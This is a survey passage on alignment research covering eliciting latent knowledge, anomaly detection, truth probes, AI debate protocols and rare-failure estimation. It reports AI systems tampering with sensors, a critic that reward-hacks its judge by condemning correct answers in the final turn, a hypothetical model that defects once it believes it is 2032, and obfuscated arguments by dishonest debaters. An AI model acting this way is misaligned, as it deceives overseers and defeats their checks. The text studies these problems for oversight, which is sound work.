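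The number 561 passes for every a, although it equals 3 × 11 × 17. For any prime p that doesn't divide a, a^(p − 1) leaves a remainder of 1 on division by p. For the primes 3, 11 and 17, p − 1 is 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. So a^560 leaves a remainder of 1 on division by any of these primes that doesn't divide a, and a^561 leaves the same remainder as a. If one of the primes does divide a, both remainders are 0. Since a^561 and a leave the same remainder on division by all three primes, they also do on division by 561.

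Composite numbers that pass the test in this way are called Carmichael numbers. The test gives the same result whether a number passes because it is prime or because of a coincidence among its factors.

Carmichael numbers are so rare that a random search would seldom find one, but adding a condition to the search can make them common among the results. For example, if the search is for multiples of 3 above 3 that pass the Fermat test for every a, no prime qualifies, so every result is a Carmichael number, such as 561. Similarly, footage of a safe diamond may nearly always mean that the diamond is safe, but become unreliable once a powerful AI searches for plans that produce such footage and also meet some difficult goal.

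A better test detects that 561 is composite. If n is prime, the only remainders whose squares leave a remainder of 1 on division by n are 1 and n − 1. But 2^140 leaves a remainder of 67 on division by 561, and 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1. The Rabin–Miller test searches for numbers like 67 and detects any composite number with high probability.

So the two mechanisms can be told apart in the case of primality, and Christiano knew of no clear example where this is impossible. He still gave only "maybe a 20% chance" that the claim that different mechanisms can always be distinguished has a precise version that is both true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering. The claim would be surprising if true because it would have to cover every possible circuit, and it is hard to look for counterexamples when nobody has defined "distinct mechanisms". Mathematicians used the Fermat test long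 before they found fast, reliable tests in the 1970s. Training might likewise find a network that works like the Fermat test and never find the program that would expose its mistakes.

If no program that is practical to run can distinguish the mechanisms, interpretability would not help, because understanding the predictor would not reveal which mechanism was at work. Rewarding honest answers would also fail, because the reporter couldn't learn to give them. Developers would have to rely on something else, such as sensors so well protected that fooling them is harder than guarding the diamond. Christiano thought that even then such problems might be manageable for a long time, possibly until AI was well beyond human ability.

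### Anomaly detection in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, the plan also had a problem with events that are new but harmless. A former ARC researcher imagined a thief who uses a swarm of nanobots and an AI that saves the diamond with its own swarm. If training included no nanobots, it is unclear whether the diamond is safe "for the usual reason". A detector that raises the alarm at every new kind of drill would be useless. The researcher added that nobody at ARC had a working algorithm, or much idea what one would look like.

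ARC's proposed remedy relied on half-finished tampering looking incoherent. If an AI was rigging two cameras, removing half its actions may leave one camera showing the diamond and the other not. Removing half of an honest AI's actions may let the thief get the diamond, but the cameras will still agree. Checking every subset of 100 actions would take 2^100 checks, though the researcher expected that a cleverer search could avoid this. The remedy has a more serious problem when the thief is also rigging cameras. An honest AI defends all the cameras, so removing half its actions leaves some of them rigged, and the remedy wrongly flags the AI for tampering.

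Experiments have had mixed results. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested many detectors on models that had deliberately been given odd behaviour. Some detectors worked well on some tasks, but "no detector is effective across all models and tasks." They judged that the technique might suit uses where mistakes do little harm, but that higher-stakes uses would need better detectors and better tests.

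The tools may be part of the problem. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), sparse autoencoders and similar methods identify which features are active in a network. Anomaly detection, however, requires identifying which mechanisms are active, and those depend on the network's weights. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) points out that existing detectors also assume an unusual mechanism will leave a recognisable pattern in the activations, which attackers have shown they can disguise. The paper still considers detection more feasible than a full account of a large network, which it calls intractable, because a detector only has to flag unusual activity for closer study.

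Anomaly detection took up about a third of ARC's research in 2022, but Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, marks it "optional" among the five ingredients of ARC's plan. ARC now works mainly on estimating from a network's weights how often the network will fail. Winer was giving a personal view and doesn't say that anomaly detection is infeasible.

### Looking for truth inside language models

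Researchers have also tested whether they can extract knowledge from existing language models. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues published a method that trains a linear probe without telling it which statements are true. It turns each question into a pair of statements, one answering yes and the other no. The probe reads the model's activations for each and outputs p⁺ and p⁻, its probabilities that the two statements are true. Training makes

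(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

as small as possible. The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 score 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 score 0.25.

The method was on average about 4 percentage points more accurate than asking the models directly, across six models and ten sets of questions. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites this result, and evidence that models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, as a sign that models often have relevant knowledge before they express it reliably.

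However, the formula has no term for truth. Any property that holds for exactly one statement in each pair can score a perfect 0, including "a person would believe this", so the human simulator problem arises even in a system this simple. Reversing every answer also leaves a perfect score unchanged, so the score alone doesn't determine which of the probe's outputs means "true". Armstrong and Mindermann's learner similarly couldn't distinguish a person's values from their exact opposites.

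Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved in 2023 that arbitrary features can satisfy the formula. In their experiments, this kind of method tended to find the most prominent feature, such as the opinion of a character mentioned in the prompt. The same year, Fabien Roger examined the original method and found more than 20 unrelated directions in the activations that classified statements about as accurately as the one the method had selected. The knowledge may well be in the activations, but a consistency test is not enough to identify it.

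Researchers can check an elicitation method properly if they plant the knowledge themselves, because then they know what the model knows. Conmy, Cywiński and Marks (2025), in *Eliciting secret knowledge from language models*, trained models to know a secret word, a secret instruction or the user's gender, and to act on it. They then measured whether techniques that read the model's internals, and others that used only its outputs, helped an AI auditor guess the secret. Planting the knowledge also makes the problem easier in one respect, because the auditor already has the concept of a word or a gender. In the hardest cases that Christiano and colleagues describe, the model's knowledge doesn't match any concept people have.

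*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tries to train a model to report what it knows. During training, developers vary the quality of oversight from example to example and tell the model how good it is each time. When they later use the model, they tell it that an ideal evaluator is judging it, and hope that it will use what it knows to satisfy that evaluator.

In the prize contest, ARC had considered a closely related idea in which a model learns from a series of increasingly careful judges, each labelled with a number. ARC objected that the model might simply learn how the training data was produced. If asked for a judge far better than any in the data, it could treat the request as a mistake, or imitate a judge who is only slightly better and would still be fooled by a good enough fake.

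## Debate between AI systems as a check on hard answers

A judge who would be fooled by a convincing wrong answer might do better if a second AI were rewarded for exposing its flaws. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems this way in *AI safety via debate*. Two copies of a model each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which copy gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and both copies are trained to win. Debate is a method of scalable oversight, meaning supervision of AI systems on tasks too hard for people to judge directly.

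In one example, two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The human judge sees this one line of argument, in which each side has chosen its strongest reply, rather than a full comparison of the two places. Similarly, an amateur can't tell whether a professional's first move in the board game Go was good, but can count the score after two strong players have finished the game.

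The debate proposal depends on the claim that, in a debate between AI systems, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues said that whether this holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

### What unlimited debaters could settle

To get a theorem, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H, which reads a question q and the debaters' statements and outputs yes or no. The more statements the debaters make, the harder the questions H can settle:

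| Statements | Alice can win if | Class of questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) | P |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂ᵖ |
| Polynomially many | ∃x ∀y ∃z … H(q, x, y, z, …) | PSPACE |

With one statement, Alice supplies a solution x and H checks it. With two, she needs an x that wins against every reply y Bob could make. By a standard result in complexity theory, every question in PSPACE can take the form in the last row, with "some" and "every" alternating polynomially many times. So if both debaters play perfectly, Alice wins exactly when the answer is yes.

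A debate can shrink a huge question to one small step, as an example about counting primes shows. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to give separate counts for 0 to 7 and for 8 to 15. The true counts are four and two, so if hers add up to seven, at least one must be false. If she claims four and three, Bob challenges the upper half, and she splits it into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob challenges 12 to 15, where only 13 is prime. Alice claims one prime in 12–13 and one in 14–15. Bob challenges the second pair, and she has to claim that 15 is prime. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, so Bob wins.

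Four rounds of halving cover 16 numbers, and 200 rounds would cover 2^200, or about 10^60. The judge only has to add up pairs of counts and test one number at the end. The same halving works for a long simulation, where it narrows the debaters' disagreement to a single step.

Bob's job is much harder than the judge's, because he has to know which half contains the lie. The best method of counting primes that Irving and colleagues knew of takes about 2^(n/2) steps for n-bit numbers. For 200 bits, that is about 2^100 steps, far more than any computer could run. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues called their complexity results "analogies only" and did not expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE. They wanted to show that the judge's limits need not restrict the models.

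A later result supports them on the judge's workload. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) counted how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. If a circuit of s gates can answer the question, log₂ s + 3 bits are enough, or about 33 bits for a billion gates. This count does not include the time the debaters need to work out what to write.

### Cross-examination and rival proposals

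Christiano and Beth Barnes extended the theorem to NEXP, the exponential-time counterpart of NP, by adding cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater. The opponent can later question the copy, which doesn't know which part of the argument the debate has since moved on to. A dishonest debater must therefore settle the details of the whole argument in advance or risk contradicting itself.

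Researchers have ranked other oversight proposals by the same measure. Training a model to imitate a person reaches only P, if P stands for what the person can do unaided. In amplification, a person answers questions with help from a model, which is trained to imitate the answers the person gives with that help. A first analysis placed amplification at PSPACE, the same as plain debate, and a later proof raised it to exponential time. Market making, in which one model predicts what a person will conclude and another looks for arguments that would change the prediction, also reaches exponential time. If people can follow references to texts too long to read in full, and nobody can tamper with the references, then amplification and market making reach every problem that a program can decide.

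One critic pointed out that nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P. If so, no trained system could play as well as these theorems assume, and a safety argument that assumes perfect play would not apply to it. Another participant replied that the complexity classes are an analogy in which P stands for what people can do, and machines can certainly do more than that. The reply is reasonable but incomplete, because the analogy must also include the debaters' limits, and the result changed when researchers included them.

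### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates between people about physics problems. Barnes and Christiano recruited judges who passed a test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics problem wrong. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, used ambiguous words and steered attention away from weak points. Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to counter each tactic, partly through cross-examination, but found another they could not counter.

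In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong. There is a simple recipe for making one. To defend a false claim F, pick a related claim A that is about as likely to be true as false, and assert two things:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these assertions is false, and a debater who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which. The dishonest debater can defend each in the same way with a new uncertain claim, which gives four assertions, again with exactly one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, and after twenty there are over a million, so checking one at random will almost never find the false one.

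Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two secret primes. The question is whether it has any prime factors (other than itself, if it were prime). The honest debater says that it does, because a fast test T reports that the number is not prime. Two claims support this:

1. A certain lemma, L, is true.
2. L implies that T is always right when it says that a number is not prime.

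The dishonest debater says that there are no factors, picks some number X, and also makes two claims:

1. There is no prime factor below X.
2. There is no prime factor above X.

The smaller of the two secret primes is below the square root of RSA-2048 and the larger is above it, so one of the claims as worded is always easy to reject. The trick works if both claims are about only the smaller prime and X splits the range where that prime might be.

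The honest debater then knows that one of the two claims is false but not which. Someone who could always identify the false claim could find the factor by halving the range about 1,024 times, which would break the encryption that relies on such numbers. The dishonest debater makes the same complaint about the honest argument, that one of the claims about L must be wrong but it is hard to tell which. If the judge asks for more detail, both arguments expand into ever smaller claims. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step in the dishonest one, so the judge can reliably tell them apart only by checking a large share of the steps.

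Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that finding a mistake in a short proof is much easier than factoring a huge number, so failing to find a mistake is good evidence for the proof but not for the claims about X. Honest and obfuscated arguments about physics were harder to tell apart. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had studied. The honest arguments were also long, and two of them had around 30 claims each before the debaters had laid out half of the argument. The judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater.

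A reader suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument was obfuscated. The reply was that an expert's suspicion may come from a feeling, built up over many physics problems, that an approach will get messy. Debate has trouble with knowledge that comes from patterns in data instead of step-by-step reasoning, and most of a trained network's knowledge is of that sort. The evidence was also limited, because Barnes and Christiano had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

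They concluded that their earlier hope, that a short debate could stand in for an exponentially long argument, had been "overly optimistic". If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, people can trust only conclusions in the class MA, which contains NP and lies inside PSPACE. For questions in MA, a debater can write out a complete argument of polynomial length, and a judge who may check parts of it at random will rarely be fooled.

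### Writing the whole argument out

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, worked within this limit and asked how little human judgement a debate could need. The basic protocol has three steps:

1. Alice writes out all her reasoning, including a prediction of what a person would say wherever the reasoning calls for human judgement.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
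3. The judge checks that step, and asks a person at most one question.

If the reasoning takes T steps, an honest debater needs only about T log T steps to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Obfuscation doesn't work, because each step is simple enough for Bob to check and he has time to check them all. Even for a contract with a million clauses, a human would need to answer only one question.

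People often disagree, so the paper has a second protocol in which each human answer has some probability of being yes. This protocol requires that if every probability is off by at most δ, the chance of reaching a given conclusion changes by at most Kδ. K is about 1 when the conclusion depends on the average opinion of n people, but it grows with n when the conclusion depends on whether an odd number of them said yes, because one changed answer reverses the result. The number of human answers needed grows with K² but not with the length of the argument.

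To settle one challenge, the published protocol collects 192 × (150K)² × log 100 answers, which is about 20 million when K = 1. Theorists rarely try to make such constants small, so a better version may need far fewer answers, but nobody could afford to use the current one for even one training example.

Writing out the argument is a bigger burden. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the work, an AI may answer a question quickly with a rule of thumb that condenses its whole training set, while an argument that people could check might be as long as the training set. Suppose an AI's reasoning has a million steps, and each takes a million simpler steps to justify to a person. The full argument then has 10^12 steps. If Alice wrote out only her million steps and then expanded the one Bob challenged, she would write two million. But Bob may not be able to tell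 which step is wrong until someone expands them, so this shortcut brings back the problem of obfuscated arguments.

### Asking the opponent for probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) keeps the shortcut but changes Bob's role. Alice splits her claim into q subclaims, and Bob gives a probability for each instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim until a person can judge what is left. If Alice is right about the direction of Bob's error, she earns points in proportion to its size.

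Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and nobody knows which. Bob says each has a 90% chance of being true. Alice can pick one and say that 90% is too low. She will usually be right, but Bob will be off by only ten percentage points. If she does the same in the next round, he will be off by about one point. Alice therefore earns very little, and Bob never has to locate the flaw.

Alice also loses with some good arguments, because she can win with a true claim only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong. A conclusion that needs all ten of its subclaims has ρ = 10, while one that rests on a clear majority of the evidence can have a ρ of about 4, regardless of how many pieces of evidence there are. If every available argument is unstable, the protocol rejects the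 claim even when it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe way to fail, and they think people should distrust any argument that stacks many uncertain judgements.

Bob also needs computation that grows with q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims, because he has to keep track of every combination of true and false subclaims. This is about 10^10 for ten subclaims and over 10^91 for 99, so Alice has to split her claims into very few parts.

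The main theorem in the first version was wrong. It defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the others, and the proof did not work. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the mistake and repaired the theorem by using each subclaim's overall probability instead. They are co-authors of the corrected version of July 2026. The corrected guarantee still has two weaknesses. It holds on average over a set of questions, so the protocol can fail on some of them. It also shows only that for each dishonest strategy Alice might use, Bob has some winning strategy, which may depend on hers in a complicated way.

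### Ruling out fragile arguments

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026), Li, Xun and colleagues removed both weaknesses. In their protocol, Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to mistakes in her list. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit ρ, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and Alice has to defend it in the next round. After d rounds, a person judges the remaining subclaim.

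In one example, a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers are sound and support it. Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is lying about at least 17 of her 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he finds a lie at least a quarter of the time, which corresponds to a sensitivity of 4. If Alice had said that only 50 papers support the claim, a single lie could reverse the result, and Bob would find it only one time in 50. The sensitivity would then be 50, and the protocol would reject her argument before anyone checked a paper.

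Suppose each of the 99 subclaims rests on 99 more, and each of those on another 99. At depth 3 there are 99³ = 970,299 final claims. Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of following a lie at each level, so he catches Alice in at least 1 of every 4³ = 64 runs on average. If the debate is repeated 293 times, he has at least a 99% chance of catching her at least once, and each run takes one human judgement.

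| Depth | Final claims | Average runs to catch a lie, sensitivity 4 | Sensitivity 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 4 | 50 |
| 2 | 9,801 | 16 | 2,500 |
| 3 | 970,299 | 64 | 125,000 |
| 6 | 9.4 × 10^11 | 4,096 | 1.6 × 10^10 |

Bob only needs to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, not to know which of them are false. The guarantee holds for each question separately, and honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning it is each one's best choice whatever the other does. This should make training easier, since neither model has to learn a special reply to each trick. However, Alice must be able to answer all her own subclaims and find a stable way to divide up the question.

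Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol of this kind can do much better. Their proof assumes a checker who sees the whole tree of claims, has an honest Bob to help, and may ask m questions about the final claims. If the sensitivity is at least 4 at each of three levels, there is a set of final claims that would overturn the conclusion if they were false, and the checker has at most an m/64 chance of asking about any of them. If the checker misses them all, the case where the conclusion is true looks the same as the case where it is false. To be right 99% of the time in both cases, the checker needs at least 63 questions, including any that Bob answers by predicting what a person would say.

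The work required still grows exponentially with depth, reaching about 10^12 at sensitivity 4 and depth 20. If the conclusion needs every one of its subclaims, the sensitivity equals the number of subclaims, and debate takes as much work as checking them all. This result is much weaker than the PSPACE one, though arguments that rest on much overlapping evidence can still become far easier to check.

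### Treating human judgement as a black box

The lower bound assumes that the only way to learn about human judgement is to ask a person (or predict the answer). Known protocols let a single untrusted machine prove the answer to any PSPACE problem to a polynomial-time checker, with no opponent. But these protocols work on the code of the computation, and nobody has the code of human judgement. For that reason, Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could adapt them, though they leave open that a milder assumption about human judgement might help.

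*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) removes the opposing debater by restricting the task. The result must stay the same if up to a fraction ε of the human answers are wrong, so the judge can check only a sample. If the result can tolerate errors in 1% of the answers, the simplest version needs a small multiple of 100 checks. The method doesn't assume that one of two equally able models is honest, but it requires the whole computation to be fixed in advance, while a debater can work out its argument as it goes.

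No protocol can check every computation of this type quickly, so each proposal has to assume something. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) replaces the honest opponent with digital signatures. Whoever answers a question signs the answer, and the AI uses the signatures to prove it has not made any answers up. This is useful if the answers come from a database or a laboratory. If they come from people, someone still has to give and sign every answer the computation uses, so the method reduces the checking but not the human judgement required.

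### Experiments with language models

Even a correct theorem about best play does not establish what training will find. The strongest evidence so far comes from a Google DeepMind paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). They trained a model on competition-style mathematics, using a weaker, fixed model as the judge that supplied the reward. The judge saw only the solution in the baseline, while in the debate version a critic trained from the same model first argued against the solution.

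The baseline model soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is known as reward hacking, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the model kept its gains. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two extra points. Developers would use debate where they have no answer key, so they could not tell when to stop training before the model got worse.

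The critic needed a length limit, which isn't part of the theory. In early runs its critiques kept getting longer, and it won almost every debate because the judge favoured long texts. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this, but they also keep the critic from explaining a subtle point properly. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to hacking the judge by default. They discuss a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the critic learned to attack correct solutions. In some debates it agreed with a solution and then condemned it in the final turn, when the other side could no longer reply. Solutions kept improving even as the judge got worse.

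These results support debate as a training method more than they support the theorems. The judge could read each solution in full, so the experiment did not test whether debaters can guide a judge through an argument too long to read.

People may judge debates better than weak models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the judges began with a false belief. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the share of correct judgements from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The two groups started ten points apart, which makes the gains harder to compare, and 57.6% is not far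 above guessing between two options. A weighted vote among several people did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

With AI judges, the same debates had mixed effects. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall was not statistically significant. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a partial explanation, finding that on code, logic and mathematics, debate beat a single adviser only when the judge was above some threshold of ability. According to Kenton and colleagues, related work by Elasky's group shows that debate without training helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

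A critic that is far more capable than the judge may also be a problem. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes experiments from 2025 that compared debate with three other oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given skill gap between the overseer and the system it oversaw, but success in all four games fell as that system grew stronger.

Earlier results had been mixed too. In 2022, short debates failed to make human judges more accurate on questions about long stories. Debate worked better in 2023 and 2024, when the debaters could quote from a text the judge could not see. Without such a text, it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first to report that training models to debate made their judge more accurate.

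Few researchers have tested the newer protocols on language models. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained models to play prover-estimator debate on long reasoning problems with checkable answers, and they describe this as the first complete test. They designed the rewards to match the theory's assumptions and still found misaligned incentives. The theory guarantees that each dishonest strategy has a winning reply, but models still have to find that reply through reinforcement learning.

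## Estimating how often a model will fail badly

Debate checks one answer at a time. Before releasing a model, developers also want to know how often it will do something catastrophic across all the requests it might receive.

In principle this question has an exact answer, because a trained model is a fixed computation. Suppose inputs x come from a known distribution D, the model M turns each one into an output, and a detector C returns 1 if the output is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. The failure rate is

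p = E[C(M(x))]

which is the average of C over D. If inputs are 100 bits long, a computer could find p exactly by running the model on all 10^30 of them. Nobody can do that, so developers run the model on a random sample and count the failures.

### What sampling costs

If failures occur at rate p, the chance of seeing at least one in N runs is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For this chance to reach 95%, N must be about 3/p, which is about three million runs for a one-in-a-million failure. Measuring the rate to within about 10% takes around 100 observed failures, or about 100/p runs.

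| Failure rate | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing one | Runs to measure the rate within about 10% | Expected failures in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 million | 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 100 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 100 billion | 1 |

Very low failure rates matter mainly because they can rise sharply when the inputs change. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's work, Hilton (2025) imagines a model that checks every input for signs of the current year. It behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032, when it starts doing something completely different. Such a model could pass every test in 2025 and still fail constantly in 2032.

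### Why training against failures has the same problem

In adversarial training, an attacker searches for inputs that make a model fail while developers train the model to stop failing on them. But a failure that nobody has found has no effect on training. If a model fails on one input in a million and each training step uses 1,000 examples, about 999 of every 1,000 steps contain no failure to learn from.

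The attacker can reduce the number of runs needed by choosing inputs on which the model is more likely to fail. If it finds a distribution on which the model fails once in 100 runs, about 300 runs are enough to see a failure. But that distribution can be hard to find. In Hilton's example, the attacker has to write newspaper articles that convince the model it is 2032, and an intelligent model may notice inconsistencies in them. Cryptography can make the right inputs even harder to find. For example, a model could fail only on inputs whose hash (a scrambled summary that is easy to compute but hard to reverse) begins with a long string of zeros. Checking whether an input meets this condition is quick, but nobody knows an efficient way to find one that does.

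Low probability estimation is the problem of estimating the probability that a model fails badly when that probability is too small to measure by random sampling. A good method would make the attacker's job easier, because the attacker could write a template with the president's name and other details chosen at random instead of having to find a convincing article from 2032. Perhaps only one version in a billion would convince the model, but if the method detected that small probability, developers could train the model to reduce it.

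Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several estimation methods on language models with one to four layers. As a stand-in for a catastrophe, they used the model choosing a particular next word, such as "tree". The probabilities of these events ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000, and each method was limited to about the computation needed for 100,000 runs of the model.

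The best methods used importance sampling, which favors inputs that make failure more likely and then corrects for this. If an input is drawn ten times as often as it would normally occur, each failure on it counts as a tenth of a failure. A method that made more use of the model's internals came second, also ahead of ordinary sampling. It split the final activations from each run into two parts and combined every first part with every second part, so 100,000 runs gave 10 billion combinations. This assumes that the two parts are independent, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that the estimates can be biased when they aren't.

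### Estimating from the weights

Hilton and his colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) still expected methods that analyse a model's internals to do better eventually, since searching for inputs can't find a trigger like the hash. An example in ARC's *Competing with sampling* shows how much computation these methods might save. Suppose that an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, that each has a probability of one in a million, and that the model's structure makes them independent. The probability of catastrophe is then 10^−18. It would take about 10^18 runs to find one catastrophic output by sampling, but only about a million runs to estimate the probability of each condition separately.

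Real networks have far more complicated structure. ARC wants a formal explanation of that structure, possibly as large as the network itself, that an algorithm can use to produce an estimate. ARC doesn't expect people to understand the structure, which distinguishes this work from most attempts to reverse-engineer networks.

In 2025 ARC set itself a standard for such algorithms, the Matching Sampling Principle. Write M_θ for a network with architecture M and weights θ. The principle conjectures that for every architecture there is an estimator G, and for every θ an explanation π not much longer than θ, such that for any tolerance ε:

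- G takes no more time, up to a constant factor, than running the network on 1/ε² samples.
- Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is what those samples would achieve on average.
- G is mechanistic, meaning that it works from the network's structure and does not generalise from samples.

ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on every network will far outperform it on highly structured networks, such as trained ones.

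Stated this way, the principle has a loophole, because π could contain the answer. ARC closed it by splitting each input into two parts. G has to estimate the average output over the second part for a randomly chosen value of the first, and π must be short enough that it can't list the answer for every value of the first part.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Its working rule is that an estimate must never rely on the assumption that unchecked cases resemble checked ones. Winer illustrates the rule with the task of estimating the average score of the numbers up to 2^30, or about a billion. A number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, 10 = 2 × 5 scores +1, and 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 scores −1.

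Suppose someone picks 1,000 numbers at random from a set of 2^30 and scores each one +1 or −1, and the scores add up to +30. Sampling estimates the average score for the whole set as 30/1,000, or 0.03. A mechanistic estimator starts by presuming that +1 and −1 are equally common and that one number's score gives no information about another's. The unscored numbers are then expected to add up to zero, so the estimate is 30/2^30, or about 0.00000003.

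If the presumption is right, the true average will typically be about 0.00003 from zero, so the mechanistic estimate is about 1,000 times more accurate than sampling. If it is wrong, the estimate could be very inaccurate. Mathematicians have proved that the two scores are equally common in the long run. Winer wrote that the independence assumption was unproved but would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. ARC claims more broadly that whenever such a presumption fails, there is a reason for the failure, and that someone could give the estimator this reason as advice.

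### Random networks

ARC has shown that this can work for one simple kind of network. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a stack of layers in which each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and typically outputs that sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied MLPs with random weights and Gaussian inputs.

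In the first layer, each z is exactly Gaussian with mean zero, and the method can compute its standard deviation σ from the weights. The neuron's average output is then σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ, which the method finds without running the network. Averaging 10,000 samples instead would typically give an error of about 0.006σ. In later layers z is only approximately Gaussian, so the method also tracks numbers called cumulants. The first two orders are the means and covariances, and higher orders measure how far the distribution departs from a Gaussian. The method passes them from layer to layer until it reaches the output.

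Wu and colleagues proved that, for MLPs with fixed depth, width n and polynomial activation functions, their best algorithm reaches a given small error n times faster than sampling, up to a constant factor. They also tested other activation functions. In experiments at width 256, the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, its most detailed version did worse than sampling.

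The method was especially good at rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with an error below 30%. It still outperformed the alternatives for events nearly 100 times rarer. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, not running time. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the algorithms often take longer than sampling because nobody has optimised them for real hardware.

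Depth is a more serious limitation. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows as (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers, n is the width, and K is the highest order of cumulant tracked. In 2026 ARC and AIcrowd, a company that hosts technical contests, offered $100,000 in prizes for better estimators. The first phase used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. For K = 3, the conjectured squared error would be 512 times larger than for a four-layer network of the same width, because L/n is eight times larger.

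Sampling worked best at that depth. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), an AI-assisted survey by a contest participant, describes a new estimator that cut the error of ARC's K = 3 method by 77% but still had about eight times the error of sampling with carefully spaced inputs. The second phase used networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. This returns L/n to 1/64, its value for the four-layer networks on which ARC's method had worked well.

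*Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes how the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has also matched sampling on several mathematical problems with random inputs. Trained networks are harder because training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the algorithm would need advice about which ones to track. ARC compares its results so far to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be a way to update the advice after each training step, which ARC expects to be much more difficult.

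### Obfuscation

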